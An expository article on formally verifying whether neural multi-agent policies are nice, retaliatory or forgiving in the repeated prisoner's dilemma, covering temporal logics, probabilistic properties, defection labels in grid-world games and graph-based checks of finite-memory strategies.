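# Formal verification of behavioral properties in neural multi-agent policies

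## Repeated games, neural policies and what counts as a proof

Formal verification of neural multi-agent policies uses mathematical proof to establish how agents behave toward one another when neural networks choose their actions. Engineers have long used formal verification to show that a chip, a protocol or a program meets a written specification in every case the specification covers. Researchers have since applied it to neural networks and, more recently, to groups of agents that run on them. Most published experiments concern aircraft, drones and small control tasks, where a typical question is whether two vehicles can ever collide. One can also ask whether an agent will ever cheat a partner that has not cheated it, and whether it will respond every time a partner does cheat. Game theorists study these questions in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

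### The game and its classic strategies

In each round, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. The textbook chapter *Direct Reciprocity* writes these payoffs as T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and requires that T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. Under the first condition, a player earns more in any single round by defecting, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), although both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Under the second, the players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other, which would earn each an average of 2.5 per round instead of 3.

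Over many rounds a defection now can cost the defector later. How much it costs depends on the other player's strategy, the rule that picks an action from the history of play. Four strategies recur in the literature:

- Always-defect defects in every round.
- Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.
- Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects forever.
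- Win-stay-lose-shift, also called Pavlov, starts by cooperating, repeats its last action after earning 3 or 5, and switches after earning 1 or 0.

A strategy is *nice* if it is never the first to defect. It is *retaliatory* if it answers a defection with a defection within a stated number of rounds, and *forgiving* if it cooperates again within a stated number of rounds after the other player does. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that tit-for-tat has all three properties. Grim trigger never forgives. Win-stay-lose-shift is nice, but against always-defect it alternates between defecting and cooperating, because each mutual defection earns it 1 and makes it switch. Against a player who defects once and then cooperates forever, it keeps defecting, because each round earns it 5.

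How patient players must be to sustain cooperation depends on how defection is punished. Suppose a player values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now. Against grim trigger, steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ) and defection is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ), so cooperation is at least as good when δ ≥ 1/2. Against tit-for-tat, a player can defect once, gain 2, and restore cooperation by accepting 0 instead of 3 in the next round. The player does not benefit from this if 3δ ≥ 2, so δ must be at least 2/3. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) makes the general point that tit-for-tat needs more patient players than grim trigger does.

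Tit-for-tat became famous by winning both of Axelrod's 1980 computer tournaments. But a 2024 analysis of 45,600 tournaments, which *Direct Reciprocity* summarizes, found that Axelrod's rules for success do not generalize. Since niceness does not guarantee a high score, the reason to verify it is that other players can rely on it.

### Neural policies

A policy is the rule that maps what an agent has observed to its next action. In a neural policy, a neural network computes this mapping. A feed-forward network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which takes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple function to each sum. The most common choice is the ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer produces one score per action.

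A feed-forward network gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, so it can play tit-for-tat only if the input includes the other player's last move. A policy with no access to the past can sustain nothing but mutual defection, according to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, whereas a single bit of memory is enough for grim trigger or tit-for-tat. Recurrent policies carry their own memory, a vector of numbers known as the hidden state, from round to round. Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, uses recurrent networks small enough to write down in full. The input x is three numbers: two encode the opponent's previous action and one marks the first round. The hidden state h has 32 entries, and each round the network computes

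h(t) = max(0, A·x(t) + B·h(t−1) + b)

and then two action scores, C·h(t) + c. The matrices and offsets hold 1,218 numbers in all.

If the agent always takes the action with the highest score, the policy is deterministic and "never defects first" is either true or false. If the agent instead samples from a softmax over the scores, every action has some probability above zero, so in exact arithmetic no such policy is strictly nice. A policy that defects with probability 0.001 in each round has about an 18% chance of defecting at least once in 200 rounds. For sampled policies, it makes more sense to ask how likely a violation is.

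### Reciprocity by hand and by training

Tit-for-tat takes one line of code, and anyone reading it can tell that it is nice, meaning that it never defects first, but nobody can tell this by reading a trained network. Reciprocity also rarely appears in a trained network by accident. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to raise its own reward, and two ordinary learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma typically end up defecting unconditionally. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) attributes this partly to the fact that each learner's environment changes as the other learns. It proposes a policy that takes long histories spanning several games as input, so that it can detect how its co-player learns and influence it.

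*Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) trains an agent against a "detective", an opponent that approximates the best possible reply to the agent's current policy. If the detective gains more by defecting against the agent, it will defect, so training pushes the agent toward making cooperation the detective's best choice. In a six-round prisoner's dilemma, the agent, a two-layer feed-forward network, learned tit-for-tat. When the researchers removed a training term that rewards the agent for doing well against a copy of itself, the network learned to defect in the first round and mirror the opponent afterward. Two such agents defect against each other for the whole game if they mirror exactly.

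Some designs combine a hand-written rule with learned parts. Like approximate Markov tit-for-tat, the agent in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) switches between a learned cooperative policy and a learned defecting one. The cooperative policy alone was easy to exploit. With switching, the agent got a high level of cooperation from an opponent trained with a standard algorithm that had failed to cooperate in the same games.

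### What test games leave open

The evidence for learned reciprocity usually comes from a set of games. *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (2020), by Bowen Baker, reports how often a recurrent agent defects over ten rounds against an opponent that always defects and one that always cooperates. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports mean reward per round over 256 games for each of eight training runs. Such results show that a policy usually reciprocates, but a policy can average close to the cooperative payoff and still occasionally defect without provocation.

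A policy is nice if it never defects first. If a deterministic policy's only input is the other player's moves, a single game of N rounds against a constant cooperator is enough to test whether it is nice for those N rounds, because unbroken cooperation is the only possible history until somebody defects. The game doesn't show what the policy would do in round N + 1. Suppose one hidden unit starts at 0 and grows by 0.001 per round, and the network defects when that unit exceeds 1. This policy cooperates for 1,000 rounds and defects in round 1,001, so ten thousand test games of 200 rounds each would not reveal the defection.

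Retaliation is harder to test, because it has to hold after every sequence of moves the opponent might make. There are 1,024 such sequences over ten rounds and more than 10^15 over fifty. If a network fails to punish only after one particular 20-move pattern, an opponent playing at random produces that pattern in its first 20 moves about once in a million games. If 10,000 independent games show no violation, one can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 0.03% per game, but only for opponents drawn the same way as the test opponents, which excludes an opponent that searches for the network's weak spot.

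Aghajohari and colleagues compared their agents with agents trained by an earlier method, POLA, in the Coin Game, a small grid world in which each player can collect its own coins or take the other's. The POLA agents retaliated more effectively against an opponent that always defects, with an average return of −0.03 against −0.11 for the new agents. An agent that never retaliates would get about −0.31. The researchers then used an algorithm to search for the most profitable way to play against each agent. Against POLA agents, it earned more by defecting than it could have earned by always cooperating, while against the new agents it settled on cooperation. Because the search is only approximate, its failure to exploit the new agents is good evidence, but not proof, that they can't be exploited.

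### What a proof consists of

Verification checks a statement about all possible games, not only a sample of them. It needs a model of the agents, which here consists of the network's weights and the rule for turning scores into actions. It also needs a model of their surroundings, including the rules of the game, what each player observes, and what the opponent may do. Finally, it needs a property written precisely enough for an algorithm to check. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) sets up its problems this way. For a single decision, it asks whether any input in a given set leads the network to a forbidden output. For behavior over time, it adds the dynamics of the environment and asks whether any sequence of events from the starting states breaks the property.

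A proof about a policy holds only for the environment that was modeled, including the other player. Proving that a policy never defects first against tit-for-tat does not establish what it does against an opponent that defects at random in round 40. To cover every opponent, the model has to let the other player choose any action in each round.

A verification method is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved, and *complete* if, given enough time, it always reaches either a proof or a counterexample. A *counterexample* is a specific input or sequence of moves that violates the property, such as one after which a supposedly retaliatory network fails to punish a defection. Testing can find counterexamples, but except in very small systems it cannot show that there are none.

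A method can be sound without being complete. Suppose that over some set of inputs the score for cooperating is always 0.7 and the score for defecting stays between 0.2 and 0.6, so the network always cooperates. A fast method might compute only that the defection score lies between 0.1 and 0.9. That range is correct but too wide to prove that the network always cooperates. Complete methods avoid this problem, but verification is NP-hard for ReLU networks, and the worst-case running time of these methods grows exponentially with the size of the network.

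The smallest case, the two-layer network of Aghajohari and colleagues, needs no special machinery because it can receive only five inputs: the start of the game and the four possible outcomes of the previous round. If the agent always takes the top-scored action, it is nice exactly when it cooperates at the start and after mutual cooperation, and it retaliates at once exactly when it defects after both outcomes in which the opponent defected. Evaluating the network on those four inputs is therefore enough to check both properties for games of any length. The researchers plotted the learned cooperation probabilities for all five inputs, which fully describes the policy, but they offered the plot as an illustration, and their agent samples its actions rather than always taking the top-scored one.

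### How far anyone has verified reciprocity

For larger cases, nobody appears to have published a proof that a trained neural policy in a social dilemma is nice, or that it is retaliatory, over all future rounds.

Crayton comes closest. Crayton compiles some 1,218-weight recurrent networks directly from small state machines such as tit-for-tat and trains others to imitate such machines by gradient descent. Before using a network, Crayton runs it on every opponent sequence up to a stated length and discards it if it ever departs from its target. The check is exhaustive, so it amounts to a proof for that many rounds. For example, a network that matches tit-for-tat on every sequence of ten moves is nice and retaliatory for those ten rounds. The drifting hidden unit described above shows why the guarantee doesn't extend to longer games. Training also failed to reach an exact match for the two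 largest machines. And these networks copied strategies that someone had already written down, whereas the agents of Aghajohari and colleagues arrived at theirs by pursuing reward. Crayton verified the networks to get reliable answers for testing a language model's ability to read and repair network weights.

Formal work on hand-written strategies goes further. *PDL as a Multi-Agent Strategy Logic* (2013) expresses tit-for-tat as a short formula. Dineen, Haque and Bielskas (2020), in *Formal Methods for An Iterated Volunteer's Dilemma*, used PRISM, an automatic checker for probabilistic models, on a repeated game in which the group benefits if someone volunteers to bear a cost. Their players are components of the model, not neural networks. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) contains theorems, checked in the proof assistant Lean, about the outcomes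 when programs read each other's source code before they play.

Verification work on neural agents has mostly avoided mixed-motive settings. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) checks networks with memory against temporal specifications on standard reinforcement-learning benchmarks. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates how often recurrent policies violate a property in navigation and cooperative tasks. In one navigation environment, it estimates a rate below 1%, with a stated margin of error and confidence. This estimate is useful, but it doesn't prove that violations never happen. Marzari and colleagues limit their definition of multi-agent verification to fully cooperative teams. They write that agents with partly opposed interests introduce strategic opponents and worst-case behavior,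 which changes both the meaning of the problem and its difficulty.

The gap is at least as wide for agents that run on large language models. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports no earlier work using formal verification to check that such agents follow a negotiation protocol. Its proposed system inspects individual messages during a negotiation, and gives up guarantees about all possible negotiations to run fast enough for live use.

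## Stating reciprocity as a formal property

An algorithm can check whether a policy is nice, meaning that it never defects first, only if that property is written as a precise formula. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for verifying computer programs in 1977, provides a notation for such formulas. An LTL formula is true or false of one course of play, the complete record of both players' actions in every round.

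### Operators on a course of play

Let c_i stand for "agent i cooperates in this round" and d_i for "agent i defects in this round", with c_j and d_j for its opponent. LTL combines such atoms with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and adds operators that refer to later rounds. Take a course in which j defects once and i plays tit-for-tat:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
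| Agent i | C | C | D | C | C |
| Agent j | C | D | C | C | C |

A formula has a truth value at each round. If nobody names a round, the value at round 1 counts.

- X d_i ("next") is true if i defects in the following round. It is true at round 2 and false at round 1.
- G c_i ("always") is true if i cooperates now and in every later round. It is false at round 1 and true from round 4 on.
- F d_i ("eventually") is true if i defects now or in some later round. It is true at round 1 and false from round 4 on.
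- c_i U d_j ("until") is true if j defects now or later and i cooperates in every round before that. It is true at round 1.
- c_i W d_j ("weak until") is true in the same cases, and also if j never defects and i cooperates forever.

If both players cooperated forever, c_i U d_j would be false, because j's defection never comes, while c_i W d_j would be true. The full grammar needs only two temporal operators:

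φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

Here p is any atom. The other operators are abbreviations: F φ is (true U φ), G φ is ¬F ¬φ, and φ W ψ is (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ.

### Never the first to defect

A first attempt at niceness is c_i W d_j: agent i cooperates until j defects, and forever if j never does. This is slightly too weak when both players move at once. Suppose both defect in round 1. Then d_j is already true, the formula asks nothing of i, and the course passes. But i chose its move before it could see j's, so its defection was not a reply to anything. Agent i must therefore still cooperate in the round in which j first defects, and is free only from the next round on:

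c_i W (c_i ∧ d_j)

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* includes a "release" operator, R, that expresses this directly. The formula d_j R c_i requires the atom c_i to be true up to and including the first round in which d_j is true, or in every round if d_j never is.

The two versions can differ on a single course of play, but they are equivalent for a deterministic policy whose opponent may do anything. If such a policy defects in round t after unbroken cooperation, it does so whatever j plays in that round, so there is also a course in which j cooperates in round t and i defects first, which violates both versions. The versions can differ when the opponent's policy is also fixed. Against an opponent that always defects, an always-defect policy satisfies c_i W d_j but fails the stricter formula.

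### Retaliation and forgiveness

The strictest form of retaliation is a defection after every defection by the other player:

G (d_j → X d_i)

Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, praises a narrower trait, readiness to respond to an "uncalled-for defection". A simple way to capture this is to count only defections that j commits while i is cooperating:

G ((c_i ∧ d_j) → X d_i)

The same-round test for "unprovoked" is rough. Two tit-for-tat players can fall into a cycle of alternating defections, and the formula counts each defection as unprovoked even though it is a reply to the one before. A finer test would also look at i's move in the previous round.

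The weakest of the three forms allows a delay of up to k rounds, where XX means "two rounds later" and X^k "k rounds later":

G ((c_i ∧ d_j) → (X d_i ∨ XX d_i ∨ … ∨ X^k d_i))

If k is large, a policy can satisfy the formula while rarely retaliating. With k = 10, it can tolerate ten defections, defect once and then start again. Under the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, an opponent that always defects averages about 4.6 points per round against this policy, which averages about 0.1. A limit on how much a strategy can lose is a separate kind of property. Axelrod began his tournaments believing that one should be slow to anger, but concluded that a quick response works better because a player who gets away with several defections learns that defection is profitable. If F d_i replaces the list of rounds, there is no deadline, and no finite game can refute the formula, since a policy that has not yet retaliated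 might still do so.

For forgiveness, one can ask that i cooperate whenever j has just cooperated m times in a row. With m = 1 this is

G (c_j → X c_i)

and with m = 2 it is G ((c_j ∧ X c_j) → XX c_i). A policy that punishes for two rounds after the latest defection fails the first and satisfies the second.

Win-stay-lose-shift fails this property for every m, because it never stops exploiting a steady cooperator once it has started. Yet Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, list it among the strategies that share tit-for-tat's features, forgiveness included. They have a point, because win-stay-lose-shift does return to cooperation in a different situation:

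G ((d_i ∧ d_j) → X c_i)

Tit-for-tat lacks this property because it answers a mutual defection with another defection. If two win-stay-lose-shift players are cooperating and one defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and both cooperate in the one after. After the same mistake, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting until another mistake interrupts them. So "forgiving" can refer to at least two properties, and tit-for-tat has one while win-stay-lose-shift has the other.

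### Which strategies satisfy which formulas

All five strategies in the table below depend on at most the previous round, so a first move and replies to the four possible outcomes describe each one completely. The outcomes are CC, CD, DC and DD, with the strategy's own move written first.

| Strategy | First move; replies | Nice | Retaliates after every defection | Retaliates after an unprovoked defection | Retaliates within k rounds | Forgives a cooperating opponent (m = 1) | Resumes after mutual defection |
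|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C; C, D, C, D | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Grim trigger | C; C, D, D, D | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | C; C, D, D, C | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Always-cooperate | C; C, C, C, C | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Always-defect | D; D, D, D, D | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

Win-stay-lose-shift fails the first form of retaliation because it cooperates after mutual defection. Allowing it more rounds to retaliate does not change this. If j defects in rounds 1 and 2 and cooperates afterward, win-stay-lose-shift defects in round 2 and cooperates from round 3 on, so it never retaliates for j's second defection.

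Always-defect passes every form of retaliation. It passes the first because it defects after everything. It passes the second and third trivially, because both apply only to rounds in which i cooperates and j defects, and always-defect never cooperates. Always-cooperate likewise passes "resumes after mutual defection" trivially, because it never defects. No single column distinguishes the reciprocal strategies from the unconditional ones, so a verifier has to prove a combination of properties. Requiring both niceness and retaliation after unprovoked defections excludes the two unconditional strategies and keeps the other three.

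The strongest combination of properties determines every move. Niceness fixes the first move as cooperation, G (d_j → X d_i) fixes the reply to every defection, and G (c_j → X c_i) fixes the reply to every cooperation. Only tit-for-tat has all three properties, so proving them of a network amounts to proving that it plays exactly like tit-for-tat. Crayton checked this equivalence for games up to a stated length. Certifying a policy that learned a different form of reciprocity requires weaker formulas.

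Definitions of "nice" differ, so verifiers also need to know which one their proof uses. Wang and Lin (2020), in *Nice Invincible Strategy for the Average-Payoff IPD*, call a one-round-memory strategy nice if it cooperates in the first round and always cooperates after mutual cooperation. They also report a definition by Akin that drops the first-round condition. The agent that Aghajohari and colleagues trained without the self-play term defected in round 1 and mirrored its opponent afterward. It would be nice in Akin's sense if it mirrored exactly, but it fails c_i W (c_i ∧ d_j) in round 1.

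A retaliation formula can also be trivially true because of the opponent. If the modeled opponent never defects, every such formula holds for every policy. The same happens when two nice policies play each other, since neither ever defects. A simple safeguard is to ask the verifier to prove G ¬(c_i ∧ d_j), which states that an unprovoked defection never happens, and to expect the proof to fail. The counterexample is a run that contains such a defection, so it tests the retaliation formula.

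### From one course to every opponent

A system satisfies an LTL formula if every course that can arise from its starting states does. When i's policy is fixed and j can choose either action in every round, the system's courses are exactly those that some opponent could produce, because every opponent produces one of them and each can be produced by an opponent that plays j's moves in that order. The policy is therefore nice whatever j does if and only if c_i W (c_i ∧ d_j) is true of every course, so the formula doesn't have to mention opponents' strategies.

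A system satisfies a formula only when all its courses do, so it can fail both a formula and its negation. Tit-for-tat satisfies neither G c_i nor ¬G c_i, because it cooperates forever against some opponents and not against others.

The moves also have to be part of the model's state. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* builds its formulas from linear inequalities over the environment's state, so a model of the prisoner's dilemma would need, for instance, a variable that equals 1 when j defected in the latest round and 0 otherwise. The atom d_j then becomes "this variable is at least 1".

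### When several agents choose

Things change when i has no fixed policy, or when a group of agents can coordinate. One may then want to know what they could bring about. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) adds an operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ for this purpose. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ means that the agents in group A have strategies that make γ true whatever everyone else does. Kurpiewski, Michalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight*, give the example ⟨⟨taxi⟩⟩ G ¬fatality: an autonomous cab can drive in such a way that nobody ever dies. The grammar of ATL is

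φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ X φ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G φ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ (φ U φ)

In the prisoner's dilemma, ⟨⟨i, j⟩⟩ G (c_i ∧ c_j) is true because the two players can agree to cooperate forever. ⟨⟨i⟩⟩ F c_j is false because i cannot force j to cooperate even once. ⟨⟨i⟩⟩ G ¬(c_i ∧ d_j), which says that i can avoid ever being exploited, is true, but only because i could defect in every round. These formulas describe what the rules of the game allow, not how a trained policy behaves, since the policy may not use the strategy that makes them true.

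In plain ATL, a temporal operator must come directly after each ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ (*SAT-Based ATL Satisfiability Checking*, 2020). The formula ⟨⟨i⟩⟩ G (d_j → X d_i) breaks this pattern because its X has no ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ of its own. It belongs to the larger logic ATL\*, in which any LTL formula may follow ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023) identifies LTL as the part of ATL\* that describes all courses without naming any group, and the formulas for a fixed policy belong there. In *ATL\*AS*, Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025) list model checking as possible in polynomial time for ATL but doubly exponential in the worst case for ATL\*. One can often stay in plain ATL by giving the model a longer memory. If its state also records j's previous move, with an atom e_j for "j defected one round ago", then retaliation becomes G (e_j → d_i), and ⟨⟨i⟩⟩ G (e_j → d_i) is plain ATL.

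An equilibrium is harder to state, because the formula has to compare one strategy with another. *Reasoning About Strategies* (2011) does this in strategy logic, which has variables for strategies. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each accomplice has the LTL goal "always free". A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if no accomplice who misses that goal could achieve it by switching strategy while the other accomplice's strategy stays the same.

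### When play is random

For a policy that samples its actions, probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) replaces "on every course" with a bound on probability. P≥0.95[ψ] is true if the courses that satisfy ψ have a total probability of at least 0.95. The grammar has the same shape as ATL's:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | P⋈d[X φ] | P⋈d[φ U φ]

where ⋈ stands for ≤, <, > or ≥ and d is a number between 0 and 1. Bounded operators such as G≤200, "in each of the next 200 rounds", are common additions. Against an opponent that never defects, the policy that defects with probability 0.001 in each round satisfies P≥0.8[G≤200 c_i] and fails P≥0.9[G≤200 c_i], since its chance of getting through 200 rounds is about 82%. Without the time limit the probability of never defecting is zero.

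The position of the probability operator matters as much as the threshold. P≥1[G (d_j → P≥0.95[X d_i])] is true if, after each defection by j, the policy retaliates with probability at least 0.95. P≥0.95[G (d_j → X d_i)], which belongs to the larger logic PCTL\*, requires at least a 95% chance that the policy retaliates after every defection. A policy that retaliates with probability 0.95 each time, independently, satisfies the first formula. Against an opponent that defects 20 times, it fails the second, because it has only about a 36% chance of retaliating all 20 times.

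PCTL needs probabilities for j's moves as well as i's. When j can choose its moves freely, Kurpiewski and colleagues' logic, probabilistic ATL, combines strategic ability with probability. In this logic, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ with the bound ≥ d means that group A can ensure that a property holds with probability at least d, whatever the other agents do. They note that when A is empty, the operator becomes the probability operator of PCTL\*.

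### Games in which no action is called "defect"

The rules of the prisoner's dilemma determine when d_j is true. Researchers also train neural agents in games with movement and resources, where someone has to define when it is true. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, introduced Gathering, in which two players collect apples on a grid and can fire a beam. A player hit twice disappears from the game for a while. The eight actions are four steps, two turns, firing and standing still. The researchers argue that cooperativeness is a property of whole policies and comes in degrees. They classify a policy by how often it fires. It cooperates if the rate is below a lower threshold, defects if the rate is above an upper one, and does neither in between. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) still defines such games by two separate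 sets of policies, one for cooperation and one for defection.

A temporal formula needs a truth value at every step, so a label for the policy as a whole is not enough. One could define d_i as true at each step in which i fires the beam, and c_i as ¬d_i. A verifier might then correctly prove that a policy is nice, even if the policy rushes to every apple first and leaves the other player with nothing. Whether that counts as defection depends on how d_i is defined, so the proof establishes niceness only under that definition.

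In the Coin Game, which Eccles and colleagues also used, a player earns 1 for taking any coin and loses 2 whenever the other player takes a coin of the first player's color. This gives a clear d_j: "j takes a coin of i's color." The retaliation condition still needs rewording. Coins appear at random, so i may have nothing to take in return for a long time, and no fixed deadline k holds on every run. The deadline has to start when a coin of j's color comes within i's reach.

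In Cleanup, another of their games, apples grow only if somebody clears waste from a river, so defecting means leaving the river to others. This doesn't happen at any single step, so a label would need a window, such as "j has not cleaned in the last 100 steps", and a policy might satisfy the formula with a window of 100 steps and fail it with 50. For their third game, Harvest, in which overpicked apple patches stop growing back, Eccles and colleagues found no clear measure. They scored each picked apple by the number of other apples nearby, up to three. Turning that score into an atom requires a cutoff.

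A second family of labels classifies the partner's behavior by its effect on the agent's reward. The agent in Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, treats its partner as a defector when its own accumulated reward falls below a threshold between what it would earn if both cooperated and what it would earn if exploited. One reason to use reward is that the agent may not see its partner's actions. In their Fishery game, two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake, and cooperating means letting young fish swim across to mature on the partner's side. If d_j is "j catches a young fish", no deterministic policy can be both nice and retaliatory on every course of play. A shortage of fish looks the same to i whether j caught them or few appeared by chance, so i must either miss some defections or punish an innocent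 partner.

A payoff label avoids that problem but depends on luck. Peysakhovich and Lerer tested it in a version of Pong in which a player who scores earns 1 point and the other player loses 2. Against their agent, a partner earned 3.3 points more by cooperating than by defecting. They then changed the loss to 20 points with probability 0.1, which is the same on average. In games of 1,000 steps, the partner earned 5.7 points more by defecting, because the losses came too rarely for the agent to detect them in time. Peysakhovich and Lerer also describe a game in which a player divides money by choosing between a fair die and an unfair one. A payoff label counts a player who picks the fair die and gets an unlucky roll as having defected.

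Payoff labels are even riskier when a proof must cover every opponent. If "i defects" means that j's reward has dropped below a threshold, j can trigger the label by standing still and lowering its own reward. Every policy for i then fails niceness, even when i's actions didn't cause the drop.

A third option is to judge an action by its expected effect. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, first train a pair of cooperative policies that maximize the two players' total reward. They count an action by j as a defection if j's expected reward is higher than it would be from the cooperative action, assuming both players cooperate afterward. If these values are exact, every action labeled a defection harms i in expectation, because the cooperative policies already achieve the highest possible total and any gain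 for j requires at least as large a loss for i. The label misses spiteful actions that hurt both players, since j gains nothing from them. It also depends on there being only one way to cooperate. Eccles and colleagues point out that in Cleanup, the highest total requires some agents to clean while others eat, but maximizing the total doesn't determine which agents do which.

*What counts as defection?*, an online essay, defines defection relative to a reference set of strategies and a weight for each player. An action is a defection if it raises the player's own payoff and lowers the weighted total. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting against a cooperator meets this definition because the defector gains 2 and the total falls from 6 to 5. If the temptation payoff were 8, the total would rise to 8 and the same move would not be a defection. The standard game excludes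 that case by requiring 2R > T + S, but an arbitrary grid world need not meet this condition. The essay suggests applying the definition to Gathering with a chosen non-firing policy as the reference, and acknowledges that this choice remains a free parameter.

When nobody can write the label by hand, a network can learn it. Eccles and colleagues trained one to estimate how much each action changes the other player's future reward. In the Coin Game, its estimates averaged −0.35 for taking the other player's coin and almost exactly 0 for taking one's own. They were also negative for stepping toward the other player's coin, which the event label does not cover. A formula built on these estimates would make the second network part of the specification, so any error in the estimates would become an error in the property. The estimates are uninformative for actions that were very rare in training.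 A verifier that lets the opponent take any action would explore those rare actions too, and could return a valid proof that relies on a wrong label.

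## Checking strategies with finite memory

Niceness, retaliation and forgiveness are easiest to prove for a strategy whose memory covers a fixed number of rounds. A round of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, so the last n rounds have 4^n possible histories, or 64 for three rounds. A deterministic strategy with this memory is a table with one action per history, plus moves for the opening rounds. It is a finite-state machine whose state is the current history. Each round, the machine plays the action in its table, then drops the oldest round from the history and adds the new one.

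### From formula to graph search

If the opponent may do anything, each state has two possible successors, one for each of the opponent's moves. Drawing an arrow from every state to its successors gives a graph, and every course of play is a path through it. Tit-for-tat has four states, labeled below with its own move first.

| Latest round | Tit-for-tat's next move | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
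|---|---|---|---|
| CC | C | CC | CD |
| CD | D | DC | DD |
| DC | C | CC | CD |
| DD | D | DC | DD |

Tit-for-tat cooperates in round 1, so play enters the graph at CC or CD. To violate niceness, a path would have to reach DC or DD after passing only through CC. The arrows out of CC lead only to CC and CD, so no such path exists. Tit-for-tat also retaliates after every defection, because its next move is D in both states where the opponent has just defected, CD and DD. Games of any length use only these eight arrows, so the proof covers all future rounds.

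Checking a property without a deadline requires searching for loops. If the formula requires only that the strategy eventually retaliate, a violation is an endless path on which the strategy keeps cooperating after an unprovoked defection. Because there are finitely many states, such a path must contain a loop. Always-cooperate has one from CD back to CD. Win-stay-lose-shift fails the forgiveness formula because of a loop from DC back to DC. A model checker handles any LTL formula in a similar way. It turns the negation of the formula into a second small machine, runs it alongside the strategy, and searches the combined graph for a path or loop that the second machine accepts.

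The method requires a strategy to have finitely many states, but the strategy's moves can depend on more than a fixed number of recent rounds. Gaffney, Harper and Knight (2019), in *Memory depth of finite state machine strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, describe a machine with only two states. In state 1 it always cooperates, in state 2 it copies the opponent's move, and it changes state whenever the opponent cooperates. After a long run of mutual cooperation, the machine's state cannot be determined from any fixed number of recent rounds, so its memory depth is infinite even though its graph is tiny. The machine is nice, because it answers cooperation with cooperation in both states. It is not retaliatory, because if the opponent defects forever while the machine is in state 1, the machine always cooperates.

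### Testing whether an opponent can keep outscoring a strategy

Niceness and retaliation concern moves, but a player may also want a guarantee that no opponent can get a higher payoff than the player in the long run. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, call such a strategy defensible and test for it on the same graph. Each arrow has a weight equal to the strategy's payoff minus the opponent's in the round it represents. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an arrow into CD weighs −5, an arrow into DC weighs +5, and the others weigh 0. An opponent can keep outscoring the strategy exactly when the graph contains a loop whose weights add up to a negative number, because the opponent can repeat that loop forever.

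The Floyd–Warshall algorithm finds such loops. It starts with the weights of the single arrows and then lets paths pass through one more state at a time. For each pair of states i and j and each intermediate state k, it replaces the current lowest total d(i, j) with d(i, k) + d(k, j) if that is lower. If some d(i, i) ends up below zero, there is a negative loop through state i. For tit-for-tat the algorithm ends with these totals:

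| From \ to | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0 | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| CD | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| DC | 0 | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| DD | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The diagonal contains only zeros, so tit-for-tat is defensible. After a loss of 5, tit-for-tat defects until the opponent cooperates, wins the 5 back in that round, and only then cooperates again, which exposes it to another loss. Tit-for-tat opens with cooperation, so the first row also applies to the start of the game, and its total deficit never exceeds 5, however long the game lasts. It also never takes the lead. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) ran a tournament 50,000 times, and tit-for-tat did not win a single match.

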